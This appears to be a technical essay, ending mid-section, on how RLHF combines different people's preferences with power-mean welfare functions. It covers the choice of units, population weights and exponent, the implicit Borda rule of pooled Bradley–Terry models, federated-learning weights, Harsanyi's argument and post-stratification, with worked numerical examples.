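# Choosing the units and population weights when stakeholder rewards are combined with a power mean

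## Power-mean objectives, units and weights

Developers usually finish training a chatbot or similar AI system by asking people which outputs they prefer, fitting a model that predicts the answers, and adjusting the system until its outputs score well on that model. If people largely agree, the work is mostly statistical. If they disagree, somebody has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, because the developers optimise a single number. Economists call a rule that turns many people's outcomes into one number a social welfare function.

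The power mean is a widely used family of functions for combining stakeholders' rewards. It returns a kind of average of a list of rewards, one for each stakeholder, and a setting controls how much extra concern goes to stakeholders with low rewards. The formula does not determine who appears on the list. An entry might stand for a single person, for everyone over sixty-five, or for a client company, and each entry also needs a weight. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) takes both the list and the weights as given, which is common in this literature. Two developers who agree about everyone's preferences and about the formula can still end up with different systems because they drew up the list differently.

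### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, a developer takes a language model that can only continue text and trains it on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond to requests. Annotators then compare two responses to each prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a response. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, used about 10,000 examples for the first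 step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one of several stages in training large models, but it is still the main way to train them on human preferences that are hard to specify.

The reward model rests on an equation from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

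$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 and a gap of 2 gives 88. To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because the predictions depend only on gaps. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point, which causes problems when the scores are combined with a power mean.

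That loss does not include who made each comparison. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. When the disagreements are real, fitting the loss still combines them by a definite rule. Given unlimited comparisons and a separate free score for every response, the fitted scores rank each response to a prompt by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. This rule tends to favour answers that few people mind over answers that some people love and others hate.

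Pooled comparisons also give little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a quarter of annotators rate one response 10 points above another, and the rest rate it 0.7 points below. The pooled votes are almost exactly tied, although the first response is worth about 2 points more to people on average. Halpern and colleagues give a related case where one response is worth 2 to everyone and a rival is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages match, so anyone who dislikes inequality will prefer the first response. But a single comparison from each annotator is not enough to identify that response, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between two strong opposing views produce the same votes. Under some structural assumptions about preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the different types of voter.

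There is a case for recording who gave each label. Zhong and colleagues use an example in which half the population assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to options A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model cannot distinguish the options and may favour A or C by chance, which would leave half the people with nothing. With separate rewards for the two halves, a developer can see that B gives everyone ½. All three options still have an average reward of ½, so the developer needs both separate rewards and a welfare function that penalises inequality.

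### From a reward to a policy

A policy, in this setting, is the language model viewed as a set of probabilities over responses to each prompt. Developers look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and a larger $\beta$ permits more movement. Perfect optimisation would multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescale. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 5$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors in combining preferences that look minor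 in the reward model can become large in the finished system.

The developer estimates a reward function for each stakeholder and computes the policy's expected reward under each function, averaging over prompts and responses. The welfare function then combines these expected rewards into a single value, and the developer searches for the policy that maximises it. Zhong and colleagues search cautiously, judging each policy by the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the comparisons.

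A system can use a welfare function to choose among a model's outputs as well as to retrain the policy. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a language model drafts 16 candidate consensus statements, a reward model predicts from each participant's written opinion how much that person would agree with each draft, and the system outputs the draft with the highest welfare. The researchers varied the degree of inequality aversion during training so that they could change the welfare function at deployment.

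### The power mean

Write $u_i$ for the reward of stakeholder $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, with the weights summing to 1. The weighted power mean with exponent $p$, in the form that Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use, is

$$M_p(u; w) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad M_0(u; w) = \prod_i u_i^{\,w_i}$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary weighted average, which corresponds to utilitarian welfare. At $p = 0$ it is the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest reward, and maximising it becomes the max-min rule. For example, three stakeholders with equal weights receive 1, 4 and 16 under one policy and 5 each under another. The first policy's power mean is 7 at $p = 1$, 4 at $p = 0$ and about 2.3 at $p = -1$,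 while the second's is always 5.

| Exponent | Rewards 1, 4, 16 | Rewards 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 7 | 5 |
| $p = 0$ | 4 | 5 |
| $p = -1$ | 2.29 | 5 |
| max-min limit | 1 | 5 |

The power mean of a fixed list of rewards never rises as $p$ falls, and it always lies between the smallest and the largest reward. If the rewards are all equal, it stays the same at every $p$, so lowering $p$ penalises only unequal lists. The unequal policy in the table still has the higher power mean at $p = ½$, by 5.44 to 5, but has the lower one at $p = 0$. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes in $p$ can produce dramatically different policies, and they propose offering the decision-maker a small portfolio of policies. In a health-care example, three policies were enough for at least one of them to reach 60 per cent or more of the best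 attainable power mean at every $p$ from minus infinity to 1.

The power-mean family is attractive partly because a short set of axioms singles it out, and partly because changing one number moves smoothly between familiar moral positions. But Bradley–Terry scores do not automatically meet the formula's requirements. The rewards must be positive when $p$ is zero or below, and the ranking of policies can depend on where zero is set. Suppose two people receive 1 and 9 under one policy and 4 each under another. The geometric means are 3 and 4, so the equal policy wins. Adding 10 to every reward, which no comparison could detect, changes the geometric means to 14.46 and 14, so the unequal policy wins. Zhong and colleagues add a constant of this kind to keep rewards positive. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy, and they state their guarantees only for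 the constant they fixed. The ordinary average does not have this problem, because a shared constant raises both policies equally.

The formula also requires a reward of 4 to mean about the same for every stakeholder. Comparisons within one person's preferences do not establish this, so developers have to assume it when they choose how to normalise the scores.

### Units, weights and exponent

A power-mean objective requires choosing a unit, a weight for each unit and an exponent, and developers often make these choices together. The unit is whatever enters the formula as one entry. The weight sets how much that entry counts, and the exponent sets how much priority entries with low rewards get.

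Papers that use the same formula define its units differently. In Kim and colleagues' work, stakeholders can be the demographic groups of a democracy, the parties with an interest in a company, or abstract differences in values. For Zhong and colleagues, a party may be one individual or a stakeholder group for which several people supply comparisons. When a developer fits one reward model to pooled data, the unit is effectively a single comparison. Averaging over comparisons can give a very different result from averaging over people. If one annotator contributes 90 comparisons with an average value of 10 on some measure, and another contributes 10 comparisons averaging 2, the average is 9.2 per comparison and 6 per person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged the same measurements both ways to check that prolific annotators did not dominate, and the results differed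 by less than one point per category.

Population weights are usually set equal. Zhong and colleagues do this and describe it as a modelling and normative choice. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the weights and the exponent separately. Its units are personas, meaning individuals represented by user profiles, and a persona's "reward" is how accurately the training labels capture its preferences. The developer can collect only a limited number of human labels, uses a model's predictions for the rest, and must decide whose preferences to check. A parameter $\gamma$ multiplies the weight of everyone in a chosen target group before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the experiments the target group is 10 per cent of the personas, so $\gamma = 2$ raises its share of the total weight from 10 to about 18 per cent. The exponent is set as low as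 −5 in the main comparison.

They keep the weights and the exponent separate because the two settings address different concerns. A fixed weight makes some people count more for the purpose at hand. For example, a tutoring assistant built for guided practice might put extra weight on students who like Socratic questions. The exponent gives extra priority to whoever is currently badly served, and that priority fades as their situation improves. A student in the target group may already be well served, while the worst-served student may be outside it. The settings interact, since the exponent changes how much effect a given weight has, but a developer who combines them into one cannot tell which concern is driving the result.

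### What a group contributes

When the units are groups, the formula takes one number per group, and most methods use the average of the members' rewards. Ding and colleagues, for instance, define the minimum each subgroup must receive as an average over its members. They prove that if some allocation of the labelling budget meets all these minimums, then there are weights, equal within each subgroup, for which at least one maximiser of the ordinary weighted average also meets them. This does not guarantee a minimum for any individual member.

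Averaging rewards within each group before taking the power mean hides inequality inside the groups. Suppose there are two groups of two people. Under one policy, the members of the first group receive 9 and 1 and the members of the second receive 5 and 5. Under another policy, all four people receive 5. Both policies give each group a mean of 5, so a power mean over the two groups gives both policies the same value at every exponent, even in the max-min limit. If individuals are the units instead, the max-min value is 1 for the first policy and 5 for the second. In effect, a developer who averages within groups has chosen $p = 1$ within groups and some other $p$ across them.

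Much the same happens when no one explicitly computes a mean. If several people supply comparisons on behalf of one party, a single reward function for that party has to combine their conflicting preferences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example of how an aggregate can hide differences between groups. Two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that predicts these two figures the wrong way round still reproduces the population's 50–50 split exactly.

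Averaging over prompts flattens differences in a similar way. Suppose a policy gives two people either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, with equal chance. Averaging first gives each person 5, so the geometric mean is 5, whereas taking the geometric mean of each outcome first gives 3 every time. Kim and colleagues describe both orders and regard averaging first as more suitable when people meet the policy many times, so that luck evens out, and averaging last as more suitable when the outcome of a single run matters.

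Developers still have practical reasons to use group means. They rarely have enough comparisons from one annotator to estimate that person's reward function well, and a group provides more data. Wu and Bodhwani note that finer divisions increase sampling error because each has fewer respondents, and that they also invite unsupported assumptions about the people in them. These are reasons to choose groups large enough to measure, but they do not show that inequality within those groups is unimportant.

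### A running example

Later sections reuse the following example, changing the units, weights and exponent but not the people or their rewards. A developer must choose between two policies for a population of 100 people, of whom 60 are of type a, 30 of type b and 10 of type c.

| Type | People | Reward under X | Reward under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 8 | 6 |
| b | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 2 | 3 |

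Everyone of the same type receives the same reward, and rewards are assumed to be comparable between people. The ordinary average over the 100 people is (60 × 8 + 30 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 6.2 for X and (60 × 6 + 30 × 6 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 5.7 for Y. Moving from X to Y lowers the reward of each of the 60 people of type a by 2 points, 120 in all, and raises the rewards of the other 40 people by 70 points in total. X wins on the ordinary average, but the competing positions disagree about whether it should win.

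A developer can weight people by how many comparisons they supplied. This happens in what *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls anonymous RLHF, which fits one model to all the comparisons regardless of who supplied them. A developer can also give each of the 100 people the same weight, however many comparisons they made. Weighting groups equally gives types a, b and c a third each, although a has six times as many members as c. Intermediate schemes, such as weighting groups in proportion to the square root of their size, give larger groups more total weight but less weight per member. Instead of using labels like a, b and c, a developer can have an algorithm find clusters of annotators with similar preferences, one of the methods that Park, Liu and Kong (2024) study in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference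 Aggregation*. Some researchers ask that the policy serve a large collection of overlapping subgroups well at the same time, so one person may belong to several.

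## Letting the amount of data set the weights

When a developer fits one reward model to pooled comparisons, each comparison gets equal weight, so each person's weight is proportional to the number of comparisons they supplied. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes fitting a single Bradley–Terry model as the standard procedure for reward models and for leaderboards such as LM Arena, which rank chatbots by users' votes.

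### The case for pooling

Pooling is simple because the developer needs no record of who made which comparison, no list of groups, and no opinion about how much each group should count. It also makes full use of the data if all annotators are giving noisy judgements of the same truth. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating all annotators as identical and every comparison as an independent sample from the same distribution. Every comparison is then equally informative, so any other weighting wastes information. For example, if one annotator makes 500 judgements of some quantity and another makes 10, an average that weights the two people equally has 13 times the variance of one that weights every judgement equally.

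Even when annotators are all judging the same true reward, some are less reliable than others, and some crowdworkers click at random to get paid faster. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore give each worker $s$ a competency $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1 and set the probability that the worker prefers $y$ to $y'$ at $\sigma(\beta_s(r(y) - r(y')))$. A value of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 a random clicker, and −1 someone who answers backwards. Their algorithm estimates the rewards and the competencies together, without an answer key. If a worker's estimated competency is 0, that worker's comparisons have no effect on the estimated rewards, however many there are. So even if there is one true reward, counting all comparisons equally is right only if annotators are about equally reliable.

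This correction can fail badly if there is no single truth. Someone who sincerely ranks responses in the reverse of the majority's order produces the same comparisons as someone who answers backwards. The algorithm would estimate a negative competency for the sincere person and count their choices as evidence for the responses they rejected.

The one-truth assumption is hard to check. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. This could reflect real differences in taste, or noise if the two responses were often nearly equal in quality. Repeated judgements by the same person would help to separate these explanations, but platforms rarely collect them. In some datasets, even different people's judgements can't be compared. PRISM assigns one participant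 to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without annotator identities.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that pooling is reasonable when disagreement reflects error and fragile when several answers are valid. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers had 20 Malaysian participants mark chatbot responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the same three responses to each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses won majority support. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result on about 80 per cent of prompts. The participants' written reasons, which often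 appeal to local or cultural context, are better evidence that the disagreement was meaningful.

### The weights inside the pooled loss

The weights become visible when the loss is regrouped by annotator. Let annotator $i$ supply a set $D_i$ of $n_i$ comparisons, out of $n$ in total, and let $y_j^+$ and $y_j^-$ be the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $j$. Then

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j \in D_i} -\log \sigma\big(r(y_j^+) - r(y_j^-)\big) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, L_i(r)$$

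where $L_i(r)$ is the average loss on annotator $i$'s own comparisons. The two sides are equal for every $r$, so pooling comparisons is the same as averaging people's losses with weights $n_i/n$. An annotator with 500 comparisons counts 50 times as much as one with 10.

Differences in how much data people supply can reverse a decision. In the running example, policy X averages 6.2 over the 100 people and policy Y averages 5.7, so X wins. Suppose each person of type a supplies 10 comparisons and everyone else supplies 40. Type a makes up 60 per cent of the people but supplies only 600 of the 2,200 comparisons, or 27 per cent. If the developer weights each person's reward by the number of comparisons they supply, X averages 4.7 and Y averages 5.5, so Y wins.

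The share $n_i/n$ is a share of the loss, which is not quite a share of influence. During training, each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force of $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. The force is 0.1 if the model gave the annotator's choice a 90 per cent chance, and 0.9 if it gave that choice a 10 per cent chance. Dissenters therefore push harder per comparison, and the scores settle when the total opposing forces balance. With only two responses, this happens when each response's predicted probability of winning equals its share of comparisons won. If one response wins 80 per cent of comparisons, the fitted model predicts that split correctly but also scores that response higher, so the policy learns to produce it more often.

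### Why the pooled ranking is a Borda count

The same balancing happens with more than two responses: at the optimum, each response's average predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its average observed win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher observed win rate must have a higher score. This is why the pooled model ranks by Borda count, as the previous section noted. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the Borda count result for hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity.

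Their paper includes an example with three options, which can be written as three kinds of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Reward from A | Reward from B | Reward from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Option A has the highest average reward, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also wins 60 per cent of the votes against each rival. The Borda score is an option's average win rate against all three options, counting a tie with itself as half a win. A scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, B scores (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60, and C scores 0.33, so the pooled model ranks B first. In this case the Borda rule helps the minority, since 40 per cent of annotators would get no reward from A.

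That protection depends on how many comparisons each person makes. The theorem describes a randomly drawn annotator, but a pooled dataset gives more weight to annotators who make more comparisons. Suppose the 60 per cent who like A make 12 comparisons each and everyone else makes 10. Their share of the data rises to 64 per cent, A's score becomes 0.595 and B's 0.589, so A wins. Developers can also lose the protection through routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues note that many reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the model. Fitting to majority votes produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A wins both of its contests.

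A minority does worst when it cares a lot and the majority cares only a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The information would help low-income students far more than it would bother the others, but pooled comparisons don't record how strongly people feel.

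Giving every student the same weight would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's Borda score is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's own ranking. A gain of 20 points therefore counts the same as a gain of 2 if both move the option by the same number of places. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant doesn't meet that condition, because it matters far more to some students than the alternatives do. Ignoring intensity also has an advantage, since the researchers warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

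The researchers also trained reward models on real data with two conflicting standards, labelling some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and mixed the labels so that the prompt did not reveal which standard applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe response and one that complied with a harmful request. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness labels in 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. The researchers did not vary the proportions of the two kinds of label, so the experiment doesn't measure how far extra data on one side would have moved the model trained on both.

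### A simulation with equal groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured how much pooling harms the groups it serves badly. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed and technical responses respectively, with 80 to 85 per cent consistency within each group. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the data, then grouped the data into three clusters and fitted a model to each. The pooled model agreed with 46.9 per cent of choices and the separate models with 67.9 per cent. With separate models, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

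The researchers call one group the majority and the other two minorities, and conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate. But all three groups have 20 raters, and each rater judged between 15 and 18 prompts, so each group had about a third of the total weight and the amount of data cannot explain why one group did better. The baseline is also weak, since its accuracy of 46.9 per cent is within sampling error of a coin toss when a quarter of the raters (roughly 240 comparisons) are held out for testing. The simulated raters, whose tastes depend on length and style, are much simpler than people, and the researchers tested only reward models, without training a policy. The simulation is better evidence for a different problem, which is that a single set of scores fits conflicting preferences badly even when every group supplies the same amount of data.

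### Phones, hospitals and countries

Federated learning raises the same question about weights. In this method, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, start from the average loss over all $n$ examples and regroup it by client:

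$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $F_k$ is the average loss on those examples. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) gives a version in which each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples. The alternative is to weight each client by $1/K$. The survey *No Peek* (2018) presents a "naive" form of federated learning that averages the selected clients' updates equally. If three clients hold 900, 90 and 10 examples, weighting by examples gives them weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, while equal weighting gives each a third. Under equal weighting, one example from the smallest client counts 90 times as much as one from the largest.

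If every client held a random sample from the same source, both rules would have the same target model, and weighting by $n_k/n$ would be less noisy. McMahan and colleagues point out that data on phones aren't like this, because people use their phones differently and some use them far more than others. The weights then affect whom the model serves best, and the better choice depends on what a client represents.

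For a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, $n_k/n$ minimises errors per word typed, while $1/K$ minimises the average person's error rate. Using $n_k/n$ is reasonable for a convenience feature, because the people who type most also use the predictions most. A hospital's number of records depends on how many patients it treats and how it keeps records. If one hospital scans each patient five times and another scans each patient once, $n_k/n$ gives each patient at the first hospital five times the weight. Weighting by patients instead of records would fix this if the model is only for these hospitals. If it is meant for hospitals that have not joined yet, there is a case for $1/K$, because each participating hospital is one sample of local practice. For countries, data volume reflects wealth, internet access and language, and may have little to do with population. Yet $1/K$ would give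 a person in a country of one million 100 times the weight of a person in a country of 100 million. Some researchers instead train for the worst-served client.

The weights depend on who takes part as well as on the formula, however carefully it is chosen. McMahan and colleagues expect phones to take part only when they are charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. They note that American and British English speakers will tend to plug in at different times, so the mix of participants can depend on the time of day.

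### What the annotators are for

Whether it is defensible to weight human preferences by data volume depends on why the developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority over the system as representatives of the public. Coyne applies the distinction to how developers select, instruct and check annotators and combine their answers, but it also bears on how much each person's comparisons should count.

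Weighting by data volume fits extension well, because annotators there stand in for the designers. It doesn't matter who labelled what, as long as they all reproduce the designers' judgement about equally well. Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, whose researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened out applicants who agreed with them too rarely. Setting a chatbot's tone is a typical use.

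The argument is weaker for evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Many judgements help because independent errors cancel out, but 500 judgements by one person share that person's blind spots. Suppose each annotator has a personal bias whose variance is a tenth of the variance of the random error in a single judgement. The most precise estimate then weights person $i$, who made $n_i$ judgements, by $1/(0.1 + 1/n_i)$. A person with 500 judgements gets a weight of 9.8 and a person with 10 gets 5, a ratio of about 2 instead of the 50 that results from weighting by number of judgements.

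Annotators may also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Coyne compares this to a poll. Pollsters do not count a respondent more for answering more questions, and they reweight the sample if it doesn't match the population. Volume weighting would be right only if each group happened to supply comparisons in proportion to its size.

Volume weighting is hardest to reconcile with the authority role. Coyne describes annotators in this role as a "mini-legislature", whose standing comes from being a random, representative sample of the public. Working faster doesn't add to a member's standing, so it is no reason to give them 50 times the influence of another member. Coyne assigns politically controversial questions to this role, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

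Most training datasets mix questions of all these kinds, and Coyne recommends a separate annotation process for each. A developer could then count comparisons for questions of tone and people for political questions. The developer would still have to combine the results into one reward signal, and Coyne leaves open how much weight each process should get.

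## Counting every person equally

If annotators act as representatives of the public, the natural unit is the person. Each of $n$ people gets weight $1/n$ in the power mean, regardless of how many comparisons they supply or which group they belong to. The developer still has to choose the exponent and decide who the $n$ people are.

### Anonymity

A welfare function is anonymous if it depends only on the list of rewards and not on who receives which. Suppose one policy gives Ana 8 and Ben 2, and another gives Ana 2 and Ben 8. An anonymous function assigns both policies the same value. A weighted power mean is anonymous only if all its weights are equal. If people $i$ and $j$ swap their rewards $a$ and $b$, the sum inside the formula changes by $(w_i - w_j)(b^p - a^p)$, which is zero for every $a$ and $b$ only if $w_i = w_j$.

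Someone who rejects anonymity has to name a fact about Ana that justifies giving her extra weight. Extra weight for the most obvious reason, that she has more at stake, would count her stake twice, because a bigger stake already makes the difference between her rewards bigger.

Pooled training fails this test of anonymity even though it ignores names. Suppose an annotator who made 500 comparisons and one who made 10 swap tastes but keep their workloads. The same two sets of tastes are present, but the fitted model changes because the tastes that determined 10 comparisons now determine 500.

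### Harsanyi's argument for the plain average

Anonymity is compatible with any exponent. The economist John Harsanyi argued for equal weights and $p = 1$ together in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, but anonymity makes them equal once everyone's utility is on the same scale.

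A two-person case shows why inequality doesn't affect the ranking under these assumptions. Policy A gives the two people 9 and 1, policy B gives them 1 and 9, and policy C gives them 5 each. Tossing a coin between A and B gives each person an expected reward of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. By assumption, society is too. Anonymity makes A and B equally good, and if society ranks gambles by expected utility, a toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. So A is as good as C, despite being far less equal. A power mean with any exponent below 1 ranks C above A, so it conflicts with one of the assumptions.

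Harsanyi also gave a more intuitive argument for the same conclusion. If you chose a policy without knowing which member of society you would be, with an equal chance of being each, your expected reward would be the average reward. You would therefore maximise the average.

Critics usually object to the coin toss step. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a society could reasonably prefer the toss to A, because the toss gives the second person a fair chance and A gives them none. A power mean with any exponent below 1 also ranks the toss above A, provided the developer averages each person's rewards over chance outcomes before combining them.

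Diamond's reply matters most for people who lose on nearly every question, since at $p = 1$ many small gains for a majority can outweigh their losses every time. Lowering the exponent helps them while keeping everyone's weight equal. In the running example, X beats Y by 6.2 to 5.7 at $p = 1$ and by 5.66 to 5.60 at $p = 0$. Y overtakes X at about $p = -0.12$ and wins by 5.45 to 5 at $p = -1$. Because each person's reward is already an average over prompts, a lower exponent helps people who lose persistently more than people who lose occasionally. A developer who lowers the exponent can still defend equal weights by appeal to anonymity, but can no longer cite Harsanyi's theorem.

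Requiring a common scale also causes trouble in practice. At $p = 1$, doubling one person's scores has the same effect on the ranking of policies as doubling that person's weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently a person prefers one to the other. Suppose two annotators care equally about a choice, but the careful one picks the better response 88 per cent of the time and the careless one 73 per cent. Their fitted gaps are 2 and 1, so the careful annotator has twice the influence on the average. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range would remove this difference, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care.

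### One person, one vote

Political equality is a reason to count people equally that does not depend on attitudes to gambles. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered Alabama's legislature, which still used an apportionment based on the 1900 census. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, and Lowndes County, with about 15,000, each elected one state senator, so a vote in Lowndes carried about 41 times the weight of a vote in Jefferson. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires states to apportion the seats in both chambers by population, reasoning that legislators represent people rather than land.

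Much of this reasoning carries over to annotators. A demographic category, like a county line, is a boundary somebody drew, and being on one side of it looks like a poor reason for having 41 times the say. But equal weights on rewards don't quite give people equal votes, because a person with strong preferences moves an average of rewards further than a person with mild ones. A developer who wants equal votes has to combine people's choices or rankings instead.

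### Annotators, users and everyone affected

The effect of weighting people equally depends on which people are counted. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. Twenty contractors label its outputs, 50 recruiters use it, and its decisions affect 10,000 applicants. If only the contractors count, the model is optimized for the preferences of 20 people who may never see it again. If only the recruiters count, it may learn to write short, confident summaries that save them time. If everyone affected counts equally, the applicants hold more than 99 per cent of the weight, although none of them labeled its outputs.

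American courts faced a similar question after *Reynolds*, which did not settle whether districts should contain equal numbers of voters or of residents. In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed Texas to count all residents, including children and others who cannot vote, partly because legislators serve them too. The case for counting the applicants is similar, since the system's decisions affect them whether or not they use it.

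Contractors are rarely the people whose welfare a developer ultimately cares about. Their comparisons are useful as evidence about users or the wider public, so it matters whether the contractors resemble those people.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification reweights a sample to match a known population. The developer divides the annotators into groups, looks up each group's share of the population, and splits that share equally among the group's annotators. If half the population is under 45 but 80 of the 100 annotators are, each annotator under 45 gets a weight of 0.5/80 = 0.00625, and each older annotator gets 0.5/20 = 0.025.

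| Group | Share of population | Annotators | Weight per annotator | Reward under G | Reward under H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 80 | 0.00625 | 8 | 5 |
| 45 or over | 50% | 20 | 0.025 | 3 | 7 |

With equal weights on annotators, policy G averages 7 and policy H averages 5.4, so G wins. With post-stratified weights, G averages 5.5 and H averages 6, so H wins. Each older annotator counts four times as much as each younger one because each represents four times as many people, so everyone in the population still counts once. If older people made up a tenth of the population, their annotators would share a tenth of the weight.

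In Wu and Bodhwani's general formula, the population's answer is the sum of each group's answer times its share. They note that the shares may differ between questions and that the formula fails if the groups overlap. For exponents below 1, the developer should apply the weights to each annotator's own $u_i^{\,p}$, because reweighting group averages would hide inequality within the groups.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, these 100 annotators give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones. It also assumes that the older annotators think like older people in general, and reweighting provides no way to check this. Older people who do online piecework may well be unusual.

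### How the choice of people changes measured welfare

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct test. The study recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The study included samples from Britain and the United States designed to match the census.

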